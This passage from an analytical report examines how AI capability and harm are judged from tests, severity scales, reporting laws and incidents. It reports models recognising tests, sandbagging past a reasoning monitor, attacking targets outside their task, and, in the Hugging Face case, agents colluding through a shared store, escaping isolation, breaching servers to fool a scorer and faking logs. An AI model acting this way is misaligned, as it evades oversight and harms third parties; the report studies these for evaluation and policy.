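A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release.

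Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, searched Astra's written reasoning for references to being tested. At the maximum reasoning effort, these appeared in 50.6 per cent of samples. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but Apollo did not consider this substantial evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

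Models seem to mention being tested less often when the tests are more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra continue each one from a saved point. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 per cent of these, far less often than in Apollo's tests, though the rate in the original work was only 0.76 per cent. All these figures exclude any recognition that the model does not put into words.

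Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulated world, where other language models produced the responses to its actions. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated targets on the internet that were not part of its task. This fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real systems. AISI does not yet know whether Astra attacked only in those cases.

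A capability test has the same problem as a propensity test if a model deliberately does worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of Sol's. Evaluators would therefore probably miss it if Astra sandbagged of its own accord, though the experiment doesn't show that it does, because Astra was following instructions.

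Refusals also lower scores, but evaluators can see them. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90 per cent if they counted as right. The threshold was 80 per cent, so whether Astra passed it depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is sensible for a safety assessment but probably overstates what the model knows.

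### What people can do with a model's help

Sometimes the danger depends on what a person can achieve with a model's answers. Astra scored 56 per cent on a set of virology troubleshooting questions on which 36 experts had averaged 22 per cent. This score does not show that a novice with Astra could work as well as a virologist, because the novice would still have to do the experiments. Many tests leave out this practical work. The framework Jin and colleagues used to compare commercial models, for example, assumes an attacker with no laboratory and does not cover anything done in the physical world.

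The best way to find out whether a model helps novices with laboratory work is to give it to only some of them and compare their results. Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in February 2026, with 153 participants. In the group with AI help, 5.2 per cent achieved the main outcome, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others.

This result gives no sign of a large benefit, but very few people succeeded. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly four people succeeded with AI and five without it. A rough 95 per cent interval for AI's effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. The trial tested the right thing, but it used models from mid-2025, which were more than a year old when OpenAI released Astra.

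### When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

Developers often respond to this uncertainty by assuming that the model has the capability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, one level below Critical, for much the same reason. Astra passed the thresholds on three of four tests for that level, but two of those three may have become too easy. OpenAI calls the rating a precaution and says it might change after further laboratory studies of how much the model helps people.

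"We cannot rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "the model can do it". Suppose the evidence puts a capability somewhere between a low value L and a high value U, and T is the threshold for a dangerous level. Then

cannot rule out the level: U ≥ T

meets the level: L ≥ T

For example, NIST's wind estimate for the Joplin tornado falls in the EF4 range, but its upper bound falls in EF5. Nobody could rule out an EF5 from that estimate alone, so a precautionary rule would require rating the tornado EF5.

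Under such a rule, a model's level can rise because the model has improved or because the tests have got worse. For example, if a test becomes too easy, U goes up even when the model stays the same. Raising the level in both cases makes sense for deciding on safeguards, but it makes precautionary levels a poor standard for checking ratings based on harm. Researchers would need to know which levels reflect demonstrated ability and which reflect uncertainty.

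Astra's cyber rating moved from the weaker claim to the stronger one in less than a month. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had placed Sol one level lower, at High.

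On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert opinions, but gave no scores. On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold. By then it had tested the model on 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed too recently to have been in its training data. Astra did much better than Sol on these, and used two previously unknown flaws during the tests.

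OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system. They supervised it but gave it no ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, although the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual defences. Astra then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In the operating system, it found a way to gain greater privileges within 12 hours.

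An outside company, Irregular, found a similar improvement but a clearer limit. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

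This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's results, since the two companies may define "hardened" differently or have given the model different amounts of time. There is strong evidence that Astra can attack some well-protected software. The first condition requires that it can attack "many" critical systems, which is more a matter of judgement because OpenAI's published account of the expert tests describes only two targets. The rating did not rely on any harm caused by Astra, which OpenAI says was not involved in the earlier break-in by its agents.

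### Limits on capability and limits on risk

OpenAI's levels are capability thresholds, so a model needs stronger safeguards once it can do certain things. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that setting limits on risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, would be more principled. For example, a company might not release a model that added more than a given number of percentage points to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. Other industries already have such limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

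The main argument for risk thresholds is that society cares about harm, and capability is only a proxy for it. A capability threshold may restrict a model that would do little harm because few criminals can use it or because its likely victims are well defended. Risk thresholds also let companies compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and so spend their safety budgets more consistently.

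A limit on risk could help set a limit on capability, using the chain from attempts to damage described earlier. Suppose a regulator will accept one damaging attack a year, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and one in ten successful attempts does damage. Then no more than 1 per cent of attempts can succeed. If criminals make 10,000 attempts, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent. The acceptable level of capability therefore depends on how many people are trying to misuse the model, which cannot be found by testing the model.

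These numbers are hard to estimate. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data from past incidents, and that companies know how people use their models while governments know more about criminals and weak points in society. Companies would also have a reason to estimate low. The paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. It also urges companies and regulators to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm, so that decisions can rely more on risk estimates later.

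One reply is that risk estimates are becoming more practical. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* breaks a risk into steps that analysts can estimate separately. This makes the estimates easier to inspect and dispute, but many of them are still guesses.

Capability tests have also become less reliable since 2024. The case for relying on capability thresholds was that test results were much less uncertain than risk estimates. However, METR's estimates for Sol differ by a factor of more than 20, and OpenAI's thresholds for new biological threats come partly from surveys of expert opinion. The advantage is now smaller, but capability is probably still easier to estimate than risk, because a risk estimate depends on a measure of capability and several other numbers.

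### Where observed harm adds information

Tests are a better guide than observed harm when evaluators can safely set a realistic task and check whether the model has done it. Observed harm is more useful when the outcome depends on real people or on behaviour that may change during testing, and when harm is common enough for analysts to learn from it without waiting for a disaster.

| Capability or tendency | Better guide | What observed harm can add |
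|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | Tests on real software | Which targets attackers choose and how well defences work |
| Completing long software projects | Tests, while the tasks are hard enough | Very little, since most failures do no recorded harm |
| Designing a new pathogen | Stand-in tests, despite their weaknesses | Almost nothing before a catastrophe |
| Helping novices in a laboratory | Randomised trials with current models | Little, since attempts are probably rare and secret |
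| Defrauding people | Tests and observed harm together | Whether the methods work on real victims |
| Exceeding instructions during ordinary work | Tests, observed harm and near misses together | Behaviour where the model has less reason to suspect a test |

Fraud is a good candidate for damage-based rating because it happens often and does measurable harm. An experiment with volunteers can show whether a model writes persuasive messages, but not how many people will send money to a stranger. However, Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI in scams and blackmail is well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are is limited.

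The most useful records of agents exceeding their instructions may come from inside AI companies, which can monitor their own use of a model and catch problems before they do damage. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had found Sol misbehaving and that OpenAI had shared the incidents. METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

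## How is the harm from an AI incident given a severity rating?

Analysts have to grade observed harm before they can compare incidents or use them to learn about the systems involved. A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) publishes one set of grades, using a language model to rate incidents from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* covers 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Like other severity ratings, these grades measure harm rather than capability. Laws that require companies to report only incidents above a certain severity have the same limitation.

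### From news report to grade

The process starts when somebody submits a news story or other report to the database. Once the database has linked the report to an incident, the tracker's software passes everything written about that incident to a language model.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version that called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms they described, and classified the incident by type of risk and cause. In the second, it received only the structured list of harms and gave each category of harm a severity level. Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the reports had contributed to wrong classifications. The model also wrote a short reason for each decision and assessed whether the reports contained enough information.

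The company Arcola AI now runs the pipeline, which has classified 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?*. Some versions of the data give three ratings for each kind of harm, one for direct harm, one for indirect harm, and one for harm that the model infers from the incident's description.

An incident is rated Negligible, the lowest level, for a given kind of harm if that harm was trivial or if the reports didn't mention any. The National Weather Service once had a similar problem when it gave EF0, the lowest tornado rating, to tornadoes that nobody had surveyed. Anyone who treats every Negligible rating as a finding of no harm will underestimate the harms that journalists seldom write about.

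### Where the scale came from

Ten of the 13 categories come from CSET's framework. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, developed it from discussions with other organisations and from classifying about 100 incidents. They count something as an AI harm only if a clear chain of events links the AI's behaviour to the harm, and the harm would not have happened without that behaviour. They call realised harm a "harm event" and potential harm a "harm issue".

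Hoffmann and Frase left severity levels for a future version of the framework. An older CSET classification had them, and the AI Incident Database still displays its definitions. That classification gave harm that nearly happened the same grade as harm that did. "Severe", for example, included cases where a small number of people were killed or gravely injured, or almost were. The tracker's levels describe only harm that happened, so a narrowly avoided crash that would once have been Severe could now be Negligible.

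The research group MIT FutureTech published detailed definitions of the levels for the original ten categories when it asked experts to forecast AI harms. These are the definitions for three of those categories.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
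| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

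The levels are very broad. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam that used AI. This scam is level 3, and it would still be level 3 if the criminals had stolen $2 million or $90 million. A disaster with 100 deaths has the same level as one with 900,000. No level covers financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

Other categories define their levels in words rather than numbers. Unequal treatment is level 3 if it is "widespread to institutionalized discrimination" and level 4 if it is "systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions". Two people can easily disagree about which description fits, whereas they only need a reliable count to grade deaths.

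### Rating one incident

In early 2026, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use to prove who they are, in less than three minutes. Applying the published definitions to this account gives these levels.

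| Kind of harm | What the account describes | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | About 35,000 email addresses exposed | 3 |
| Financial loss | None | 1 |
| Physical harm | None | 1 |
| Damage to infrastructure, property or the environment | None | 1 |
| Malicious content, unequal treatment, civil rights and democratic norms | None | 1 |

Even the privacy rating is debatable. The people who got in were researchers, so a rater might call this a contained breach of basic data and choose level 1. Another rater might count the tokens and choose level 4 if each belonged to a different person. Gomez and colleagues put the incident's severity at 2 to 3.

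They also think the harm could have reached 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the flaw. The harm was low largely because researchers found the database before anyone used it to do damage, so the grade greatly understates how serious the flaw was. The grade also provides no evidence about the capability of any AI model, because a database that badly protected would be just as easy to enter on a site without AI agents.

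### How well the model agrees with people

Mylius checked some of the tracker's ratings in 2025 and estimated that about 20 per cent of its severity ratings were one or two levels away from a human rater's. A few differed by much more. Disagreements were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers. One level can matter a great deal, since moving a financial loss from level 3 to level 4 raises its upper limit from $100 million to $10 billion.

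The MIT AI Incident Tracker now says its model's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two independent experts' ratings match each other. The tracker has not yet published the study behind this claim, and the comparison does not show how closely the experts agree. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that curators of the AI Incident Database often gave different severity ratings to the same incident.

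Most ratings are Negligible, so a simple percentage of matching ratings would be a poor test of reliability. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data from June 2026, which contained 1,498 incidents. For direct financial loss, 1,166 of these were rated level 1, so a program that gave every incident level 1 would match the tracker 78 per cent of the time. A useful test would compare ratings of the serious incidents separately, or correct for chance agreement.

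The ratings at the top of the scale are also worth checking. Ten incidents in the same data were rated level 5 for direct financial loss. Under the published definitions, each should have cost at least $100 billion, which is hard to believe. Either the model graded some of them wrongly or the tracker used different definitions.

### Why averages can mislead

The levels are ordinal, meaning that they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but it isn't one unit worse in the way that four metres is one metre longer than three.

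Suppose one AI tool causes two frauds, each costing $5 million. Both are level 3, so the average is 3. Another tool causes one fraud costing $1,000 (level 1) and one costing $5 billion (level 4). Its average is only 2.5, although it caused 500 times as much damage. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If the five levels were numbered 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100, their order would be the same, but the second tool's average would be 5.5, higher than the first tool's 3.

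If one tool, compared with another, has a larger share of its incidents at or above every level, its incidents are more severe however the levels are spaced. In the example, the first tool has a larger share at level 3 or above, but the second has a larger share at level 4 or above, so the grades alone can't show which is worse. An analyst would have to look at the actual losses.

Vei and colleagues proposed a measure called AIH to rank kinds of harm without assuming fixed distances between levels. It uses a curve that shows, for each level, what share of cases are at or below it. The area under the curve is

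AIH = f₁ × (1 − ½)/m + f₂ × (2 − ½)/m + … + fₘ × (m − ½)/m

where m is the number of levels and f₁, f₂ and so on are the shares of cases at each one. Since the shares add up to one, this simplifies to

AIH = (average rank − ½) / m

So AIH is an average of the ranks, on a different scale. Vei and colleagues show that it is a linear function of an older measure, the Criticality Index, which they describe as an average rank. Users don't have to choose the distances between levels because the formula treats every step as equal. In the fraud example, AIH would still rate the first tool's incidents as worse.

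The original AIH also ranked victims instead of incidents. The researchers took 816 annotations from another public collection, AIAAIC, and put nine groups of people and organisations in order, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. Political and economic harms had the highest score, 0.85, and financial and business harms the lowest, 0.51. Swapping up to five pairs of neighbouring groups hardly changed the order of the harms. However, across all possible orders of the groups, the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The results therefore depend heavily on a value judgement about whose harm matters most, though small disagreements about that order may have little effect.

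Giudici and colleagues applied AIH to the tracker's own severity levels. For direct harm, malicious content had the highest score, 0.359, and environmental harm had the lowest, 0.250. These scores correspond to average ratings of about 1.65 and 1.00 on the tracker's scale, which ran from 0 to 5 in that data.

### Measuring concentration instead

Giudici and colleagues mainly propose measuring how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels. They start from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to study inequality by plotting the share of all income that goes to the poorest tenth of people, the poorest half, and so on. A Lorenz zonoid extends this to several quantities at once. Each possible subset of the data is plotted as a point, based on its share of the items and its share of each quantity's total. The zonoid is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.

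For each kind of harm, the researchers counted the incidents at levels 1 to 5, with separate counts for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They then calculated two indices of how concentrated the counts were. Environmental harm ranked highest on both indices and malicious content ranked lowest. Their positions were reversed under AIH for direct harm.

At one point, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity*, only one incident had a direct environmental rating above Negligible. Almost all environmental ratings were therefore at the same level, which is close to the greatest concentration possible. The relative distance-Gini, one of the indices, is 0.461 for environmental harm. It would be 0.462 if every incident were at a single level for all three types of rating, whether that level was Negligible or Catastrophic.

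Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index value does not by itself mean that a harm is more severe or more common, but they suggest it may show which categories deserve closer examination. That seems doubtful if the index can't distinguish a category where almost nothing has happened from one where every incident is a disaster. The index may help describe the data, but a table of the number of incidents at each severity level would be more useful for setting priorities.

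### Combining different kinds of harm

An incident has up to 13 ratings, so anyone who wants a single grade has to combine them. The tracker's incident view lets users rank incidents by their highest rating, and MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level when several harms were possible. Another option is to add the ratings up, which can put incidents in a different order.

| Incident | Ratings | Highest | Sum |
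|---|---|---|---|
| A | Level 4 in one category, level 1 in twelve | 4 | 16 |
| B | Level 3 in three categories, level 1 in ten | 3 | 19 |

Taking the highest rating ignores the other two serious harms in incident B. Adding the ratings can count the same harm more than once, since a fake sexual image of a child might be rated as malicious content, a breach of privacy, psychological harm and child exploitation. Sums also depend on the number of categories. When the tracker went from 10 categories to 13, every incident's sum went up by at least three, even if nobody had learned anything new about the incident.

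Both methods assume that a level means the same thing in every category, which Mylius does not claim. Under the published definitions, a leak of 5,000 people's email addresses can be level 3 while an accident that severely injures somebody is level 2, though few people would say the leak was worse. Reporting the ratings separately is safer. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *High Severity Multiple Categories* partly does this by counting incidents with moderate or high ratings in several categories. That number almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

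### Harm that no single incident shows

The tracker rates one incident at a time, so it can't capture harm that builds up over many events, such as people losing work to AI. Gomez and colleagues examined how this limit affects governments that use severity to decide when to respond. They designed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs international coordination, then applied them to ten incidents. For each incident, they checked whether the criteria would have triggered an alert, at which step and on what evidence, and whether the result would have been different if some of the facts had changed.

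Five of the ten incidents would have led to escalation and two to a lower-level alert. The criteria excluded the other three, including an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The system worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

The scale worked less well for two cases of widespread harm. In one, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other was psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any, although regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe. The scale had no rule for combining several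 level 3 ratings.

The assessors eventually raised the ratings of both cases, because the criteria allowed them to group related events and judge the total harm. But neither case met the definition of level 4 in any single category, so the combined grade seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement. The tracker's newer categories for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation may help, depending on how they define the higher levels.

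OpenAI's figure counts people who showed warning signs while using ChatGPT, and some of them would have had the same problems without it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single conversation, there may be no way to tell whether the harm would have happened anyway. An analyst could instead look for a change in the rate over time, or compare heavier and lighter chatbot users who are otherwise similar.

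The paper recommends something like the first of these. Banks expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set limit, and AI companies could do the same for psychological harm. They would first have to agree on what to count, monitor it continuously, and then choose a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic now measure different things and publish occasional snapshots, so there is no shared baseline.

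Gomez and colleagues also want severity ratings to account for who was harmed, since a chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would be better to record the victim's vulnerability separately when estimating what an AI system can do.

The study's ten incidents can't represent every kind of harm, and other assessors might have judged them differently. But a larger sample would not fix the problem with adding up level 3 harms, because it comes from the design of the scale.

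### Laws as two-level ratings

A legal reporting threshold is a severity scale with two levels, reportable and not reportable. The European Union's AI Act calls a reportable incident a "serious incident", and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) calls it a "critical safety incident". The main kinds of harm these terms cover are as follows.

| Law | What counts | Comparison with the MIT scale |
|---|---|---|
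| EU AI Act | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | A single death is level 3, and a serious injury can be level 2 |
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage; harm from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases where a model deceives its developer | Fifty-one deaths are level 3, and $1 billion of damage is level 4 |

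SB 53's catastrophe threshold does not correspond to any one level on the MIT scale. An attack that killed 60 people would be level 3 and could exceed the threshold, while one that did $900 million of damage would be level 4 and fall short of it. Gomez and colleagues point out that the threshold also applies to a single incident, so the harm from several smaller ones is not added together.

The EU's thresholds are lower but harder to apply. A company would have to decide when harm to someone's health is "serious", or whether its model had broken one of many laws on fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach in the EU's rules for digital failures in finance. Those rules include measurable limits, such as 100,000 affected clients, and require firms to combine incidents that share a cause.

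California's law took effect in January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models already apply, but the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill originally required companies to report hacking even if it only had the potential to cause serious harm. Lawmakers later brought the bill much closer to California's law, so the original wording is a poor guide to what companies will have to report. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, as CSIS's *Toward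 a Federal Framework* notes, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

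The likely reason is that the breach caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that California's lawmakers weakened their bill so that companies would have to report hacking only when it caused physical harm.

The rule about deception is the only part of the law that does not require harm, and it seems the most relevant here. Mission Local reported from METR's investigation that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But the rule covers only deception that a model uses against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It also excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. A cyber test probably doesn't fall under that exclusion, so one could argue that the incident qualified. That depends largely on whom the agents were trying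 to deceive and how much extra risk their behaviour revealed.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but it was also unclear whether EU law required it to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law and that "property" in the definition of a serious incident seems to mean physical objects. If so, breaking into a company's computers without physically damaging them would not be a serious incident. LawAI adds that the European Commission has recognised that the definition fits AI models poorly and has used its guidelines to work around this for cybersecurity.

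Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but now want SB 53 strengthened. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also concludes that the breach shows a need for better rules on sharing information.

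GovAI recommends requiring companies to report near misses, as well as incidents that their models cause during training, testing and internal use. Companies could submit so many minor reports that officials would miss the important ones. GovAI's proposal partly addresses this by reserving independent investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI also proposes piloting legal protections for the companies that make them.

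These changes would make the records much more useful for judging capability. Under a threshold based on harm, a model that breaks into a well-defended company but does little damage may never appear in the official record, even though the break-in is strong evidence of what it can do. GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must keep and more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent. Investigators would need both the data and the tracing to work out which model was responsible and how much help it had.

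## What does a single incident show about what an AI system can do?

A single incident can show that an AI system is able to do something harmful, but a lack of incidents rarely shows that it can't. An agent that breaks into a company's servers without help can break into equally well-defended servers, at least under the same conditions. If nobody has reported such a break-in, the agent may be incapable of it, or nobody may have directed it to try, safeguards may have stopped it, or the victim may never have noticed.

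### How much one incident changes an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of this asymmetry. To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack. If it can, there is a 30 per cent chance that an incident will appear in the records within a year. If it can't, the chance is 1 per cent, because reports are sometimes wrong about what the AI did.

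Imagine 1,000 models in this position. Of the 200 that are capable, 60 have a recorded incident and 140 don't. Of the 800 that aren't, 8 have one and 792 don't. So the chance that a model is capable is

after one incident: 60 / (60 + 8) = 88%

after no incident: 140 / (140 + 792) = 15%

The incident raises the estimate from 20 per cent to 88, while a year without one lowers it only to 15. These numbers are invented, and other assumptions give quite different results from the same starting estimate.

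| Chance of a recorded incident if capable | Chance if not capable | Estimate after one incident | Estimate after none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| 30% | 10% | 43% | 16% |
| 2% | 1% | 33% | 20% |
| 95% | 1% | 96% | 1% |

In the second row, incidents often happen for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability, so a single incident is much weaker evidence of that ability. The third row could describe a model that hardly anybody can use, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability. A clean record is strong evidence only in the last row, where a capable model would almost certainly have caused a recorded incident.

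The chance that a break-in by an AI agent is recorded seems to be well below 95 per cent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic found them in a review of 141,006 test runs, which it began after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. It managed to contact two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

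The review missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident in them, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An analyst who checked the public record in June 2026 would have found none of these break-ins, although at least two had already happened.

### Four questions about credit

Even when an incident is real, the harm may owe little to the model's ability. Before crediting it to capability, an analyst needs to answer four questions:

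- Would it have happened without the AI?
- How much did people contribute?
- How weak was the target?
- Were safeguards on?

Hoffmann and Frase count a harm as an AI harm only if AI was necessary for it. When people misuse a model, it is useful to compare what they did with what they could have done using ordinary software or hired help. If a gang would have sent the same fraudulent emails a week later without the model, the incident shows that the model can write such emails but not that it made the gang more dangerous. This comparison is less useful when an AI agent attacks somebody on its own initiative, because no person was planning the attack. In that case, it is better to ask whether a weaker model would have managed it too.

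People involved in an incident may choose the targets, supply the tools and correct the model's mistakes. The more they do, the less the incident shows about what the model can do alone, though victims still have good reason to care what people and models can do together.

An attack on an easy target shows only a low minimum for what a system can do. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, its models relied on basic methods and exploited no complex flaws. One model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it got into one company's systems. This shows that it could find a weak system among thousands, which is worrying but much less than being able to break into a chosen company.

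When testers have switched off a model's safeguards, an incident is still good evidence of what the model can do, but weaker evidence about the product the public uses. An incident that happens with the safeguards on also shows that somebody, or the model itself, could get past them.

An incident can also be evidence of propensity, especially if the system did something harmful that nobody had asked for. Poor containment (failing to keep a system away from things it could damage) may then explain why the behaviour affected people outside the test.

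### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

Some security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would have let other companies check for the same attackers in their own networks. The attackers had relied largely on existing hacking tools, which made it harder to tell how much Claude had added. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes overstated its success, for instance by claiming to have found login details that did not work.

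The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent also doesn't measure how difficult the AI's share of the work was. If an attack takes 1,000 steps and the AI does 900 of them, the other 100 may include choosing the victim and spotting the one result worth pursuing. A state-sponsored group could probably have attacked many of the same organisations without Claude, but more slowly or with more staff. The campaign is therefore better evidence that AI can increase the speed and number of attacks than that it can get past defences that had previously held. It is unclear how well the victims had defended themselves.

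Claude's safeguards were on, and the attackers got around them partly by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. This suggests that Claude tends to comply with harmful requests when they are disguised. Containment was not a factor, since the attackers used a commercial product.

Officials deciding whether to respond may only need to know that AI had a clear role in the attacks. An analyst rating the model would also need to know what the human operators did, which only Anthropic and the attackers can know in detail.

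### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is much better documented. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to attack a program using one specified flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the events for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

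The agents were supposed to work in isolation. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not allow an attack. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents joined in.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that would prove success. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the codes in the wrong way. Hundreds began looking for a way to fool the scorer, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR's investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

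The breach is strong evidence of capability because no person directed the attack. It shows that these agents, working together over several days with reduced safeguards, could get into a large technology company's servers. According to Anthropic's account of OpenAI's disclosure, they had also used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and reach the internet.

A breach by a group of agents does not show that one agent could do the same. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Testing one agent at a time could miss what a group can do, and crediting the whole breach to a single agent would rate that agent too highly.

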